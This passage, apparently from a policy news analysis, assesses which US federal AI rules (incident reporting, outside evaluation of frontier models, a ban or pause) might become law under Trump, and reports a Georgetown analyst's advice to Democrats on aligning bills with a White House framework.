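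Incident reporting seems the most likely federal requirement. It is in the bipartisan House draft, companies can do it cheaply, and the administration's task force is considering it. Mandatory outside evaluation would be harder to pass, though the companies accepted a voluntary version in the accord. A ban or a general pause seems very unlikely to become law while Trump is president, unless another incident changes his mind or the minds of many Republicans.

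Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the framework the White House sent Congress in March, which covers child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI. Trump would be more likely to sign a bill that kept to those subjects, but such a bill could become the main federal law on AI without requiring any safety tests of frontier models.
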